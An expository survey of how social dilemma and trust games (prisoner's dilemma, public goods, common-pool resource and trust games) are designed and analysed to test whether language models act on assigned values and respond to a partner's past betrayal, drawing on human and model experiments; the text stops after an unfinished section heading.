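# Social dilemmas and trust games as tests of how language models act on assigned values and past betrayal

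## What these tests ask and how the games work

Social dilemma tests put a language model in a game where each player gains by acting selfishly, but all end up worse off if everyone does. Economists and psychologists have run such games with people since the 1950s, and researchers have run them with language models in the last few years. One use is to test whether a model acts on the values assigned to it, and whether it still does so after a partner betrays it.

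Suppose a model is told to value other players' payoffs exactly as much as its own. The model and its partner each hold $10. The model sends $5, the experimenter triples it, and the partner keeps all $15, which leaves the model with $5 and the partner with $25. Each player then gets another $10, and the model must decide whether to send again. If it adds up both payoffs, it should, because every dollar it sends gives the partner three, even if none comes back. A model told to care only about its own payoff should stop, unless it has reason to expect better from the partner this time.

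The experimenter varies the assigned values, meaning the priorities a model is told, steered or trained to hold for the test. The experimenter also varies the betrayal history, the record of the partner's earlier defections or failures to return money. Each round yields an action, here the amount sent, and usually a reasoning trace, which is the text the model writes while deciding. Reasoning is value-conditioned if it starts from a given set of values and changes when those values change. Neither the action nor the trace is enough on its own to show this, because a model might send $5 every time regardless of its assigned values, or write about equal concern and then send nothing.

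### The prisoner's dilemma

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes two robbery suspects in separate cells, each deciding whether to confess. Each gets a better deal by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both confess than if both stay silent. In the abstract game, staying silent is called "cooperating" and confessing is called "defecting". The payoffs are T (temptation) for defecting against a cooperator, R (reward) for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) for mutual defection and S (sucker) for cooperating against a defector. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S.

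*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cooperation among language model agents, uses the payoffs T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. If the other player cooperates, a player earns 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the other player defects, a player earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is therefore a strictly dominant strategy, meaning that it earns more than cooperation whatever the other player does. Yet if both players defect, each gets 1, when each would have got 2 if both had cooperated.

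Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing their own choice alone. Some other games have a Nash equilibrium even though no player has a dominant choice. Each suspect can identify a dominant choice from their own payoffs, without predicting what the other will do. In an equilibrium, the players' choices are best replies to one another, so a player who wants to reach one may have to predict the other's choice.

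With these numbers, a player who cooperates gives up 1 and adds 2 to the other's payoff. The game can therefore test values, because a player who puts enough weight on the other's payoff should cooperate. Some definitions also require R ≥ (T + S)/2, which holds here since 2 is more than 1.5. Without this condition, two players who took turns exploiting each other could do better than two who always cooperated, and it would be less clear that "cooperate" was the helpful move.

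### Pools and shared stocks

In a public goods game, players contribute to a pool that the experimenter multiplies and shares out equally, whoever contributed. Write e for each player's starting money, c for a player's own contribution, m for the multiplier and n for the number of players. The payoff is then

e − c + (m/n) × (total contributions).

The dilemma appears when m lies between 1 and n, because each unit contributed then creates more than one unit for the group but returns less than one to the contributor.

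The three-player version in CoopEval fits this formula with e = 1 and m = 1.5. If all three contribute their unit, the pool grows to 4.5 and each player gets 1.5. If one player contributes nothing, the pool is 3, so the two contributors get 1 each and the free-rider gets 2. If nobody contributes, everyone keeps 1. Contributing always costs a player a net half unit, so keeping the money strictly dominates, as defection does in the prisoner's dilemma.

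In a common-pool resource game, the good already exists, and players harvest from a shared stock that regrows but can run out. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) lists fisheries, forests, grazing ranges, irrigation systems and groundwater basins as real examples. In a small version of the game, four boats fish a lake that holds 80 fish, and whatever remains after each season's catch doubles, up to a limit of 80. If each boat takes 10, 40 fish remain and the lake refills. If one boat takes 20 and the rest take 10, only 30 remain, and the next season starts with 60. The first boat gains 10 extra fish, but the next season's stock is 20 smaller for all four boats. If every boat takes 20, no fish remain and the stock can't recover.

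The classic laboratory version leaves out regrowth. Ostrom (2002), in *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*, describes eight subjects who each receive 10 or 25 tokens per period. They can invest tokens in a shared activity, whose returns rise and then fall as the group invests more, or in a private one with a fixed return. The group earns most when it invests 36 tokens in the shared activity. At the Nash equilibrium, each subject invests 8 tokens there, for a total of 64, and the group earns 39 percent of the maximum.

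That figure follows from the payoffs. The group's net gain is proportional to X(72 − X), where X is total investment, and this peaks at X = 36. If the seven other subjects invest 8 tokens each, or 56 together, a subject who invests x tokens gains in proportion to x(16 − x). This is largest at x = 8, so no one can do better by investing a different amount. The group's total investment is then 64, and its net gain is proportional to 64 × 8 = 512, compared with a maximum of 36 × 36 = 1,296.

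Real subjects overused the resource about as badly as the theory predicts, and sometimes worse. Those with 25 tokens averaged 21 percent of the best possible net yield. When they could talk before every round, with nobody enforcing what they agreed, they averaged 73 percent. When they could fine one another but not talk, they averaged 9 percent after the costs of fining. Groups that talked and then voted for their own system of fines averaged 90 percent after those costs. Another experimenter told subjects the best joint strategy, but this changed their behaviour for only one round, so talking seems to have done more than supply information. Ostrom credits it with building trust and letting people scold those who broke the agreement.

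In many sessions of the baseline experiments, the group average came close to the Nash prediction even though no subject played the Nash strategy. An average that fits a theory of selfish play is therefore weak evidence that any one player reasoned selfishly.

### The trust game

*Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995) introduced the trust game, which it called an investment game. A sender and a receiver each start with $10. The sender chooses how much to pass to the receiver, the experimenter triples that amount, and the receiver decides how much to return. If the sender passes all $10, the receiver holds $40. Returning $15 leaves the sender with $15 and the receiver with $25, so both have more than they started with. But a selfish receiver would keep the $40, and a sender who foresees that passes nothing. Reasoning back from the last move in this way gives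 the game's subgame perfect equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium in which every player's plan is also a best reply at each later stage of the game.

Berg and colleagues tested whether people would trust someone who had no reason but decency to repay them. Their design ruled out reputation, contracts and threats of punishment, and it hid each subject's identity even from the experimenters. According to EconPort's teaching summary, *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, 30 of the 32 senders sent money, and the average amount sent was $5.16. Of the 28 receivers whose senders had sent more than $1, 12 returned $1 or nothing, and another 12 returned more than the sender had sent. Senders lost about fifty cents on average.

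That loss is hard to explain if sending is purely an investment. Ashraf et al. (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, note that people who saw it that way would keep making bad investments, and consider kindness towards the other player as a partial explanation. Betrayal aversion, by contrast, would reduce sending. Eshaghi Gordji and Berahman (2025), in *The Trust-Building Game*, cite work by Bohnet and Zeckhauser showing that people demand a higher chance of a good outcome when it depends on another person than when it depends on an equivalent lottery. The amount sent therefore reflects a forecast of the receiver's behaviour, concern for the receiver's payoff and dislike of being cheated, and it cannot show how much each contributed.

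The trust game is suited to studying betrayal because the sender has to predict what the receiver will do. CoopEval includes a version in which both players choose at once between cooperating and defecting. The receiver always does better by defecting (20 against 10 if the sender cooperates, 4 against 2 if not). The sender has no dominant choice. If the receiver cooperates, the sender gets 10 by cooperating and 6 by defecting. If the receiver defects, the sender gets 0 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. A selfish sender therefore has good reason to consider a record of past betrayals, whereas that record should change nothing in a single prisoner's dilemma, where a selfish player defects whatever it believes about its partner.

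Berg and colleagues also gave new subjects a different kind of history, a summary of what the earlier 32 pairs had done. The subjects therefore learned about strangers from the same university but nothing about their own partner. The average amount sent barely changed, to $5.36. Receivers returned more, and senders now gained $1.10 on average.

### Repeated play and the standard partners

In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma one hundred times in a row. The players did not settle into constant defection, although that is the game's equilibrium. Commenting on a draft of the report, John Nash distinguished games with a known last round from games in which another round is always possible, a distinction that is still central to the subject.

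In theory, selfish players who know which round is last will never cooperate. In a 100-round game, a selfish player defects in round 100 because there is no future cooperation to protect. Both players can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate in round 99 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Nash doubted that people could carry such reasoning through a hundred moves, but they do seem to notice the end as it approaches. Eshaghi Gordji and Berahman report from earlier work that in repeated trust games, sending and returning increase over time, and then trust drops suddenly near the end.

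If the players do not know when the game will end, a selfish player can have good reason to cooperate. Let δ be the probability that another round follows the current one. Suppose the partner cooperates until the first defection and then defects for good. With the payoffs above, a player who always cooperates gets 2 per round, for an expected total of 2/(1 − δ). A player who defects at once gets 3 now and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating gives at least as high a total when δ is 1/2 or more. At δ = 0.9 the totals are 20 and 12. Repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, whatever δ is.

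So a model that cooperates in a repeated game may be generous, or it may only have worked out that cooperating will earn it a higher score. To tell these apart, experimenters need to control how the other player behaves, so they often use a scripted partner, which follows a fixed rule. The table shows the moves that four common rules produce when the model cooperates (C) in round 1, defects (D) in round 2 and then cooperates again.

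| Partner rule | Partner's moves, rounds 1 to 4 | What pays a selfish model |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C, C, C, C | Defecting every time |
| Always defect | D, D, D, D | Defecting every time |
| Tit-for-tat: cooperate first, then copy the other's last move | C, C, D, C | Cooperating, if δ is above 1/2 |
| Grim trigger: cooperate until the first defection, then always defect | C, C, D, D | Cooperating until its first defection, if δ is above 1/2 |

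Tit-for-tat became famous through the computer tournaments of the political scientist Robert Axelrod, where it did particularly well. Lu, Aleta and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research*, list always defecting, tit-for-tat and grim trigger among the strategies that human players use. A partner that always cooperates is useful in a test because it gives a selfish player no strategic reason to hold back from defecting. A model that keeps cooperating with such a partner passes up the extra money it could have earned by defecting in each round.

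### Social value orientation

To compare a player's choices with its values, researchers need a scale for the values. The usual one is social value orientation (SVO), a measure of how much weight a person or model gives to others' payoffs relative to its own. Ackermann, Fleiss and Murphy (2013) define it by the weights themselves, which can go into a joint utility function. In its simplest form this is

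U = (1 − w) × own payoff + w × other's payoff,

where w, the altruism weight, runs from 0 to 1. At w = 0 only the player's own payoff counts, and at w = 0.5 both count equally. The same information fits in an angle whose tangent is w/(1 − w). Pure self-interest is then 0°, equal weight 45° and pure altruism 90°. Negative angles describe a competitive player who will pay to make the other worse off, which no w between 0 and 1 can express.

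The standard instrument comes from Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*. A person answers six questions, each a line of possible splits between self and an anonymous other. On one of them, for instance, the person can choose anything from 100 for self and 50 for the other to the reverse. The score is

SVO = arctan[(average to other − 50) / (average to self − 50)].

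Someone who gives the other person as much as possible on every item averages 70 for self and 86.7 for the other, which gives an angle of arctan(36.7/20), or about 61°. A perfect altruist scores 61° rather than 90° because the items cover only part of the range of possible splits. Murphy and colleagues classify angles above 57.15° as altruistic, those between 22.45° and 57.15° as prosocial, those between −12.04° and 22.45° as individualistic, and those below −12.04° as competitive. A slider angle should not be read directly as a value of w.

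The slider is reliable. When 46 people took it twice, a week apart, their angles correlated at 0.915. It predicts how people play games much less well. In a second group of 100 people, the correlation between the angle and the choice in a single prisoner's dilemma was 0.239, so the angle accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in choices. People's answers to isolated allocation questions are only loosely related to how they play a game, so we shouldn't expect a perfect match from a model.

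The angle also doesn't show whether a prosocial person wants the largest total or the most equal split, so Murphy and colleagues added nine items to tell the two apart. Of 79 consistently prosocial people, 54 percent leaned towards equality and 45 percent towards the larger total. The difference matters in the opening example, where the model has $5 and its partner $25 after one betrayal. A player who wants the largest total sends again, while one who wants equal payoffs keeps its money because sending would widen the gap. Both could fairly claim to value others as much as themselves, so an experimenter who tells a model to do so has to specify which goal is meant before calling either choice a failure.

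### From people to language models

Lu and colleagues point out that running these games with language models costs less than running them with people, is easier to control and repeat, and avoids some of the ethical problems. Models also work in language, which suits research on communication, and whether they can play as people do is interesting in itself. Researchers soon began instructing a model to be altruistic, cooperative, competitive or selfish and having it play against simple scripted partners. By October 2026 the subject was established enough that *Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), gave cooperation in social dilemmas its own section.

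The other motive is safety, because models increasingly act as agents that deal with other agents, whose goals may differ from theirs. Tewolde and colleagues searched the hundreds of benchmarks on popular leaderboards in April 2026 and found only two that concerned systems of several agents. A model that behaves well alone with a user may still deplete a shared resource or keep trusting a partner who cheats, and ordinary tests would not reveal this.

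Berg's subjects took real dollars home, and Murphy's knew that a lottery might lead to one of their choices being paid out in Swiss francs. A language model receives no money. Its payoffs are numbers in a prompt, so any reason to favor higher ones has to come from the instructions or from training. A model's "values" here therefore means a pattern in its choices, with no claim about inner experience. If a model's decisions across many games fit w = 0.5, it acts as though it gave the other player's payoff the same weight as its own. The weight that fits the choices can differ from the weight in the instructions, and an experimenter can measure the difference.

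## Choosing a game and predicting what each value would do

A game can test a model's values only if different values lead to different moves. Suppose an experimenter tells one copy of a model to care only about its own catch and another copy to care equally about everyone's, and both copies take ten fish. If ten fish was the best choice under both instructions, the experimenter can't tell whether either copy followed its instruction. The experimenter can spot this problem before running any model by putting each set of values into the payoff formula and working out the best action.

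In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) drew 500 scenarios for each of three games. They varied the number of rounds, the starting money, the returns and the partner's rule so that different motives would favour different actions. In some of the public goods games, for instance, contributions help the partner but harm the environment, so a model that cares about its partner should contribute and one that cares about the environment should not. Where contributions help both, the two models would make the same choice.

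### The threshold in a public goods game

Take a public goods game with four players and a multiplier of 1.6. Each token in the pool pays 0.4 to every player, including the one who put it there. The contributor therefore loses 0.6, and the other three gain 0.4 each, or 1.2 together. If the altruism weight w applies to the others' total payoff, contributing is right when

1.2w > 0.6(1 − w), or w > 1/3.

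If w applies to the others' average payoff, the gain is only 0.4, and contributing is right when

0.4w > 0.6(1 − w), or w > 0.6.

The two thresholds correspond to SVO angles of about 27° and 56°. Murphy's prosocial band starts just below the lower one and ends just above the higher one, so a "prosocial" player should usually contribute if it weights others' total payoff and almost never if it weights their average payoff. A model told to value others' payoffs as much as its own has w = 0.5. The instruction has to say whether that weight applies to the total or the average, because otherwise the model could follow it by contributing everything or by keeping everything.

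Varying the group size can show which definition a model is using. With ten players and the same return of 0.4 each, the other nine gain 3.6 in total per token. The threshold falls to 1/7 if the model weighs the others' total gain, but stays at 0.6 if it weighs their average gain.

A single multiplier only shows which side of one threshold a model falls on. Raising it to 2.8 in the four-player game lowers the threshold for the total to 1/8, and cutting it to 1.2 raises the threshold to about 0.44. A model that contributes at 2.8 and 1.6 but not at 1.2 acts as though its w lies between 0.33 and 0.44. (Statistical methods can narrow this further.)

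In a social dilemma, cooperating raises the total payoff by definition, so anyone who gives the others' total payoff a weight of 0.5 or more should cooperate. An experimenter therefore can't use the game to distinguish equal concern from complete self-sacrifice. That requires choices in which helping takes more from the helper than it gives to others. Abels and colleagues created some by paying one player at twice the rate of the other, and they note that such scenarios are no longer social dilemmas.

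### Beliefs and values in the trust game

A player's values are the weights it gives to outcomes, and its beliefs are its expectations about what will happen. Beliefs affect the calculation in the trust game but not in the public goods game above, where a token has the same effect whatever the others contribute.

Suppose the sender expects the receiver to return a share r of the tripled money. Sending one dollar then changes the sender's payoff by 3r − 1 and the receiver's by 3(1 − r). Sending is right when

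(1 − w)(3r − 1) + 3w(1 − r) > 0.

A selfish sender (w = 0) sends only if r is above 1/3. If r is 0, a sender with w above 1/4 still sends, because the receiver's three dollars outweigh the dollar the sender loses. The table gives the predictions for three senders as their expectations fall.

| Sender's w | Expects half back (r = 0.5) | Expects a fifth back (r = 0.2) | Expects nothing back (r = 0) |
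|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Send | Keep | Keep |
| 0.2 | Send | Send | Keep |
| 0.5 | Send | Send | Send |

Betrayal moves a sender to the right along its row. It changes what the sender expects, and may change what it does, but its values stay the same. A model with an assigned w of 0.2 can stop sending after a bad enough betrayal and still be following its instructions. A model with w = 0.5 would be violating its instructions if it stopped, because each dollar it sends adds two dollars to the total, however much comes back.

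The experimenter can't infer w from the amount sent without knowing r, and the simplest way to learn r is to ask the model. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) collected models' beliefs alongside their strategies in three games. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) asked in a separate call how much a model expected back if it sent its whole $10. They had fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-32B on invented documents that portrayed users of AI assistants as either helpful to others ("prosocial" copies) or exploitative ("antisocial" copies).

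When the partner was an AI user with a record of ten generous exchanges, both the prosocial and the antisocial copies expected about $15 back. That makes r about 0.5, so a copy with any w from 0 to 1 should send all $10. The prosocial copies sent about $8.60 and the antisocial copies $3.70. If the copies acted on their stated forecasts, neither a more pessimistic forecast nor a lower w can explain that gap.

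Another approach is to rule out repayment with the triple dictator game from Ashraf et al., in which the experimenter triples the gift but the receiver can return nothing. This fixes r at 0, so an agent should give when w is above 1/4. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) found that simulated agents sent more in a trust game than in a dictator game, and attributed the difference to expected repayment. To isolate that effect, both games must triple the gift. In a plain dictator game, the receiver gets only one dollar for each dollar given, which raises the threshold to 1/2. An agent with w = 0.4 would keep its money in that game and send it in the trust game, even if it expected nothing back.

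Kumar and colleagues also replaced the partner's decision with a random device with the same record. Whatever the device did not return still went to the other participant. After ten exploitative exchanges, the antisocial copies sent $0.08 to a person and $7.19 to the device. The formula predicts equal transfers if r is the same. So either r was higher for the device, or the copies were averse to a cheating person in a way that neither w nor r captures. The gap was smaller in a second model, OLMo, whose antisocial copies sent $1.50 to the person and $3.50 to the device.

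For public goods games, *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) splits each contribution into the others' actual average, the model's error in predicting that average, and a remainder that it labels preference. It takes the prediction from the model's written reasoning. If the others give 60 percent of their tokens, and a model predicts 40 percent and gives 30, its error is −20 points and its preference is −10. But preference depends on the prediction, so it can change when the model's values don't. A model that always gives everything has a preference of 60 points when it predicts 40 percent from the others and 20 points when it predicts 80.

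### Reciprocity and dislike of inequality

So far w has been fixed, but a reciprocal player's w depends on how the partner has behaved. It might be 0.4 towards a partner who repaid and 0 towards one who didn't. After a betrayal, if it expects no repayment, this player keeps its money, as a selfish player does. The experimenter can tell the two apart by running the triple dictator game with two partners, one who repaid earlier and one who didn't. The reciprocal player gives only to the partner who repaid, the selfish player gives to neither, and a player with a constant w of 0.4 gives to both.

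Dislike of inequality also changes the prediction. Abels and colleagues use a utility function that subtracts a penalty for the gap between the two players' payoffs. For a sender with w = 0.5 who is already behind, as the model was after the betrayal in the opening example, an unreturned dollar adds 1 to the weighted payoff (half of −1 plus half of 3) but widens the gap by 4. That sender should stop sending if the penalty exceeds 0.25 per dollar of gap. With the same penalty, a sender who starts well ahead should send even if w = 0, because the dollar narrows the gap by 4.

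Varying how much money each player starts with helps distinguish a dislike of inequality from concern for the players' total. Abels and colleagues started some games with one player 30 tokens ahead.

### When selfish players hold back

In a common-pool resource game, a selfish player may show the same restraint as one who cares about others. In the earlier example, a lake holds 80 fish and the remaining stock doubles after each season. If the three other boats always take 10 fish each, the fourth can also take 10, which lets the lake refill, or take the remaining 50 and end the fishery. If the chance of another season is always 0.9, taking 10 each time yields an expected 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100 fish, so a selfish boat should take 10. An altruistic boat should also take 10, since the lake can't hold more than 80 fish and taking fewer would not increase the next season's stock.

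Their predictions differ when the future is less certain. If the chance of another season is 0.6, restraint is worth 25 fish to the fourth boat, so a selfish boat should take the 50. For the whole group, restraint is worth 100 fish and emptying the lake only 80, so a boat that counts everyone's catch equally should still take 10. The two boats should act differently whenever the chance of another season is between 0.5 and 0.8. In this game, a final season that everyone knows about can't distinguish them, because nobody can use the fish left behind and both should take all they can.

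Selfish players may take less than the maximum even in a single round. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, 2026) uses a game in which four players each take up to 30 tokens, and each token is worth 2.3 − 0.025X, where X is the total taken. The group does best if everyone takes about 11.5 tokens. At the selfish equilibrium, everyone takes about 18.4, still well below the limit of 30.

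A selfish player may take far more or far less depending on what it expects the others to take. If it expects them to take 11.5 tokens each, its best reply is about 29. If it expects them to take 30 each, its best reply is 1, because taking a second token would reduce the value of every token to zero. An experimenter who saw a model take one token might call it self-sacrifice, but the model could be acting selfishly and expecting its three partners to be greedy.

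Abels and colleagues ran three models without assigning any values, and the models' choices implied altruism weights close to zero in every game. The models' partners in the commons game still did fairly well. Heavy harvesting lowered everyone's returns in that game, so a model that pursued its own payoff had reason to limit its take.

Selfish players can have reason to contribute too. In a collective-risk dilemma, which Abels and colleagues also used, players may lose some or all of their money if the group contributes too little. Suppose a player has 10 tokens and could cover a shortfall of 5. If the shortfall would bring a 90 percent chance of losing everything, the player keeps 5 tokens by paying and an average of 1 by not paying, so a selfish player pays. If it would bring a 30 percent chance of losing half, not paying leaves an average of 8.5 tokens, so paying is evidence that the player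 cares about someone or something else.

### Choices in the design

A single round is better for testing values because cooperation can't earn a future reward. Tewolde and colleagues found that six recent models defected throughout their one-shot dilemmas. Under arrangements that can make cooperation benefit the player, such as repetition, the models mostly justified their decisions at least partly by self-interest. But a test of past betrayal also needs a history. Kumar and colleagues supplied one by showing the model a record of its partner's behaviour and then letting it make a single decision. The record can change the model's beliefs, and no later round can reward cooperation.

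When players don't know which round will be the last, even selfish ones have a reason to cooperate. In a round they know is the last, they lose that reason and no longer need to plan ahead. Abels and colleagues told models how many rounds there would be, from one to five, and analyzed final-round choices separately so that poor planning could not explain those results.

**Binary or graded actions.** In the public goods and trust games above, each token or dollar has the same effect as the one before, so the theory predicts giving all or nothing. Sending $5 out of $10 fits no value of w. It may reflect inequality aversion, uncertainty about r or a preference for round numbers. A graded choice is more useful when returns fall as players take more. In the 30-token game, if all four players share the same w and know it, each should take 18.4 tokens at w = 0, 16 at w = 0.2 and 11.5 at w = 0.5.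 Montero-Porras and colleagues also ran a version that allowed only 0, 15 or 30, where 15 is the nearest option to both the selfish equilibrium and the group's best harvest. The experimenter has to recalculate the predictions for this shorter menu. If the others take 15 each, a selfish player earns 12.75 by taking 30 and 12 by taking 15, a small difference on which to judge a model's values.

The game can be presented abstractly or as a realistic story. Abstract instructions make the payoffs clear and the predictions easy to check. A realistic setting, such as the fishery in the simulation GovSim, is closer to the work that models might do, but it can introduce influences other than the payoffs. For example, a model may spare fish because text it was trained on described overfishing as wrong. Wording can also affect a model's choices, even when the payoffs stay the same.

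**Simultaneous or sequential moves.** When players move at the same time, each has to guess what the others will do. The receiver in a trust game moves last and already knows what the sender did, so its choice involves no forecast, though it may involve gratitude. Equal concern for both players (w = 0.5) is a poor value to test in this role, because the receiver loses a dollar for each dollar it returns and so is indifferent to how much it returns, unless it also cares about equality.

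Abels and colleagues kept simultaneous moves but told each model the rule its partner would follow, so that they would not mistake a model's wrong expectation about its partner for a preference. This design is better for measuring values than for studying trust, because a betrayal adds no information about the partner when the model has already been given the rule.

### Matching games to motives

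A single game rarely isolates one motive. *Economic Games*, a guide for psychologists by Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues (2021), recommends combining games that differ in a single respect. For example, an experimenter can add a third option to the prisoner's dilemma that gives both players a fixed payoff, lower than mutual cooperation but higher than mutual defection. Thielmann and colleagues suggest that someone who defects in the ordinary game but withdraws in this one probably defected because they doubted the other player would cooperate. That seems right, but it doesn't rule out selfishness, since a selfish player who expects defection would also withdraw.

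Their comparison of the dictator game with the generosity game is more decisive. In the generosity game, the player's own payoff is fixed, and the player chooses only how much the other receives. A player who keeps everything in the dictator game but gives the maximum in the generosity game is greedy but not spiteful.

The table draws on their classification and on the thresholds above.

| Game or pair of games | What it can separate | What it leaves mixed |
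|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, one round | Self-interest from concern for the other player | Greed, rivalry and spite, which all favour defection |
| Prisoner's dilemma, with and without withdrawal | Fear of a defector from hope of exploiting a cooperator | Selfish and kind players who expect defection |
| Public goods game, one round | Self-interest from concern for others, at a threshold that the multiplier sets | Altruism and a wish for the largest total |
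| Common-pool resource game, one round | Degrees of concern for others, if the player knows what they will take | Values and beliefs, if it doesn't |
| Common-pool resource game, many rounds | Self-interest from concern for others, if the future is uncertain enough | Patience and altruism, if the future is long |
| Trust game (sender) and triple dictator game | Expected repayment from concern for the receiver | Altruism and a wish for the largest total |
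| Trust game (sender), with a person and with a random device | Objections to a cheating person from a response to poor odds | Dislike of being cheated and a wish to punish |
| Trust game (receiver) | Self-interest from fairness or generosity, with no forecast needed | Repaying a favour and giving regardless |
| Dictator game and generosity game | Greed from spite or rivalry | Altruism and a wish for the largest total |

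## Giving a model values through instructions

The simplest way to give a model values is to state them in the prompt. An experimenter can do this without access to the model's internals, and can change one sentence and rerun the same game. But the wording is hard to get right. A model told to "be cooperative" in a prisoner's dilemma can pick the cooperative move without considering the payoffs, so its choice shows little about whether it can reason from a value. Telling the model that it "values fairness" leaves open what counts as fair and how much it should give up to be fair.

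Researchers have mainly used five kinds of instruction.

| Instruction | Example | What it sets | What it leaves open | Risk of naming the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait word | "You are generous" | A general direction | How generous, and to whom | High, since "cooperative" is also the name of a move |
| Persona with a biography | A nurse with two children who has been cheated before | A whole character | Which details should affect the choice | High if the biography describes how the person treats rivals |
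| Described priority | "You care only about the players' combined payoff" | The goal itself | What to expect from the partner | Low if the model has to work out which move serves the goal |
| SVO profile | An angle, or a list of past allocation choices | The degree of concern for others | Total or average payoff, when there are several others | Low for a bare angle, higher with a label such as "prosocial" |
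| Story or cue | A folk tale about sharing | A theme | Whether the model should act on it at all | High if the characters prosper by pooling what they have |

### Early priorities and characters

In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) gave models one-sentence priorities, such as "You only care about your own payoff", and had them play dictator games in which one player chooses between two fixed splits. Typically, the player can take 600 and leave the other player 300, or take 500 and leave 700. A player who cares only about its own payoff should choose the first split, and one who cares only about the total should choose the second.

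The first draft used versions of GPT-3, and only the newer ones responded to the priorities. In the February 2026 version, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek followed the priorities almost perfectly. With no stated priority, Llama tended to choose selfishly and the other three the larger total, so the same stated priority changed some models' behaviour much more than others'.

Phelps and Russell (2023), in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, described characters instead, such as a "selfless philanthropist" and a "shrewd businessperson". They left payoffs out of the descriptions so that they could use the same descriptions in any game. GPT-3.5 played each character in a dictator game and in six-round prisoner's dilemmas against scripted partners. The table gives average cooperation on a scale from 0 to 1.

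| Role | Prisoner's dilemma | Dictator game |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Cooperative | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Control | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Selfish | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Competitive | 0.34 | 0.03 |

The roles' scores fell in a sensible order, but in the prisoner's dilemma the cooperative characters scored only 0.06 above the control group, which received either no role or a neutral one such as "You are a helpful assistant". Without that group, an experimenter might have thought the instruction caused cooperation that the model would have shown anyway.

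The selfish characters still cooperated 41 percent of the time. Some of this may have been strategic, since two of the four scripted partners played tit-for-tat. Phelps and Russell told every character, including the altruists, that the goal was to earn as much money as possible, so the altruists had conflicting instructions. In the two older versions of GPT-3.5, altruistic characters cooperated less with partners who defected. In the version from November 2023, they cooperated at least 75 percent of the time whatever the partner did.

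### What a biography brings with it

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, had GPT-4 write 53 personas, each with a name, age, gender, address, job and background, to get the variety of a human sample rather than a particular set of values. Playing these personas as senders, GPT-4 sent an average of $6.90 out of $10 in the trust game and $6.30 in the triple dictator game, where the receiver can return nothing. People in an earlier experiment sent $6.00 and $3.60. The prospect of repayment therefore added about $0.60 to GPT-4's transfers and $2.40 to people's. Most of GPT-4's apparent trust was generosity, or at least a habit of giving. Xie's team also tried direct orders to trust or not to trust the other player, and found trust easier to undermine than to increase.

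For *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) wrote biographies for 20 Portuguese characters. Four open models played these characters in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where the moves were "split" and "steal". Across 160 sessions of 15 rounds, both players split in about 74 percent of rounds. Two of the models, phi4 and Ministral 3, split in every round of most sessions, so the choice of character made little difference to how they played.

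Where the characters did differ, the reason was often unclear. A risk-taker and a detached, analytical student stole more from a cooperating partner than any other character did, including those that Leon and colleagues classed as self-interested. The partner, GPT-4.1 mini, had no fixed rule to follow, so its play may have caused some of the differences.

These biographies set beliefs and needs as well as values. One character lost the credit for her work to a colleague and now finds it hard to trust people, so she has different beliefs about partners. Another is unemployed and in debt, so he needs the money more. Other biographies come close to specifying the move. One character refuses to take advantage of anyone, even if he loses out, and another retaliates if betrayed. If the retaliating character starts stealing after a betrayal, the experimenter learns that the model can follow a plain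 instruction, but not how it weighs payoffs.

### Stories and names

Großmann, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Stories*, told copies of Llama 3.1 70B that their behaviour was influenced by a bedtime story their mother used to read them. Groups of four then played a five-round public goods game. When all four copies had the same cooperative story, they contributed between 71 and 96 percent of their tokens, depending on which of eight stories they had. Copies with no story contributed 55 percent.

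At least part of that increase came from having a story at all, since two nonsense stories also raised contributions, to 66 and 72 percent. The least effective cooperative story, a summary of the *Odyssey*, did no better than the nonsense ones. Copies explicitly told to maximize their own reward still contributed 48 percent. In groups where each copy had a different story, these reward-maximizing copies earned the most because they could free-ride on the others' contributions.

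Sreedhar, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs*, tried lighter cues on GPT-4o mini in a four-player public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6. Two players read three phrases about unity, such as "we are family", and two read three about self-interest, such as "I want to profit". The players who read about unity contributed about 65 percent of their money, and those who read about self-interest contributed about 30 percent.

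In another test, the only cue was the name of the game. Models playing the "Teamwork Game" contributed 75 percent in the first round and 55 percent in the fifth, while those playing the "Taxation Game" went from 30 to 45 percent. In a one-round experiment with people, the same names had produced contributions of 60 and 40 percent, so the name initially affected the models more than it had affected people.

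The stories' effect weakened too when one player always contributed nothing. With the most effective story, the other three players contributed 61 percent, down from 96. But a player with a fixed concern for the group's total has no reason to give less in later rounds, or when someone else gives nothing, because each token still benefits the group just as much. The stories and names therefore seem to have changed the models' opening moves without giving them a stable value to reason from.

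### SVO profiles in the centipede game

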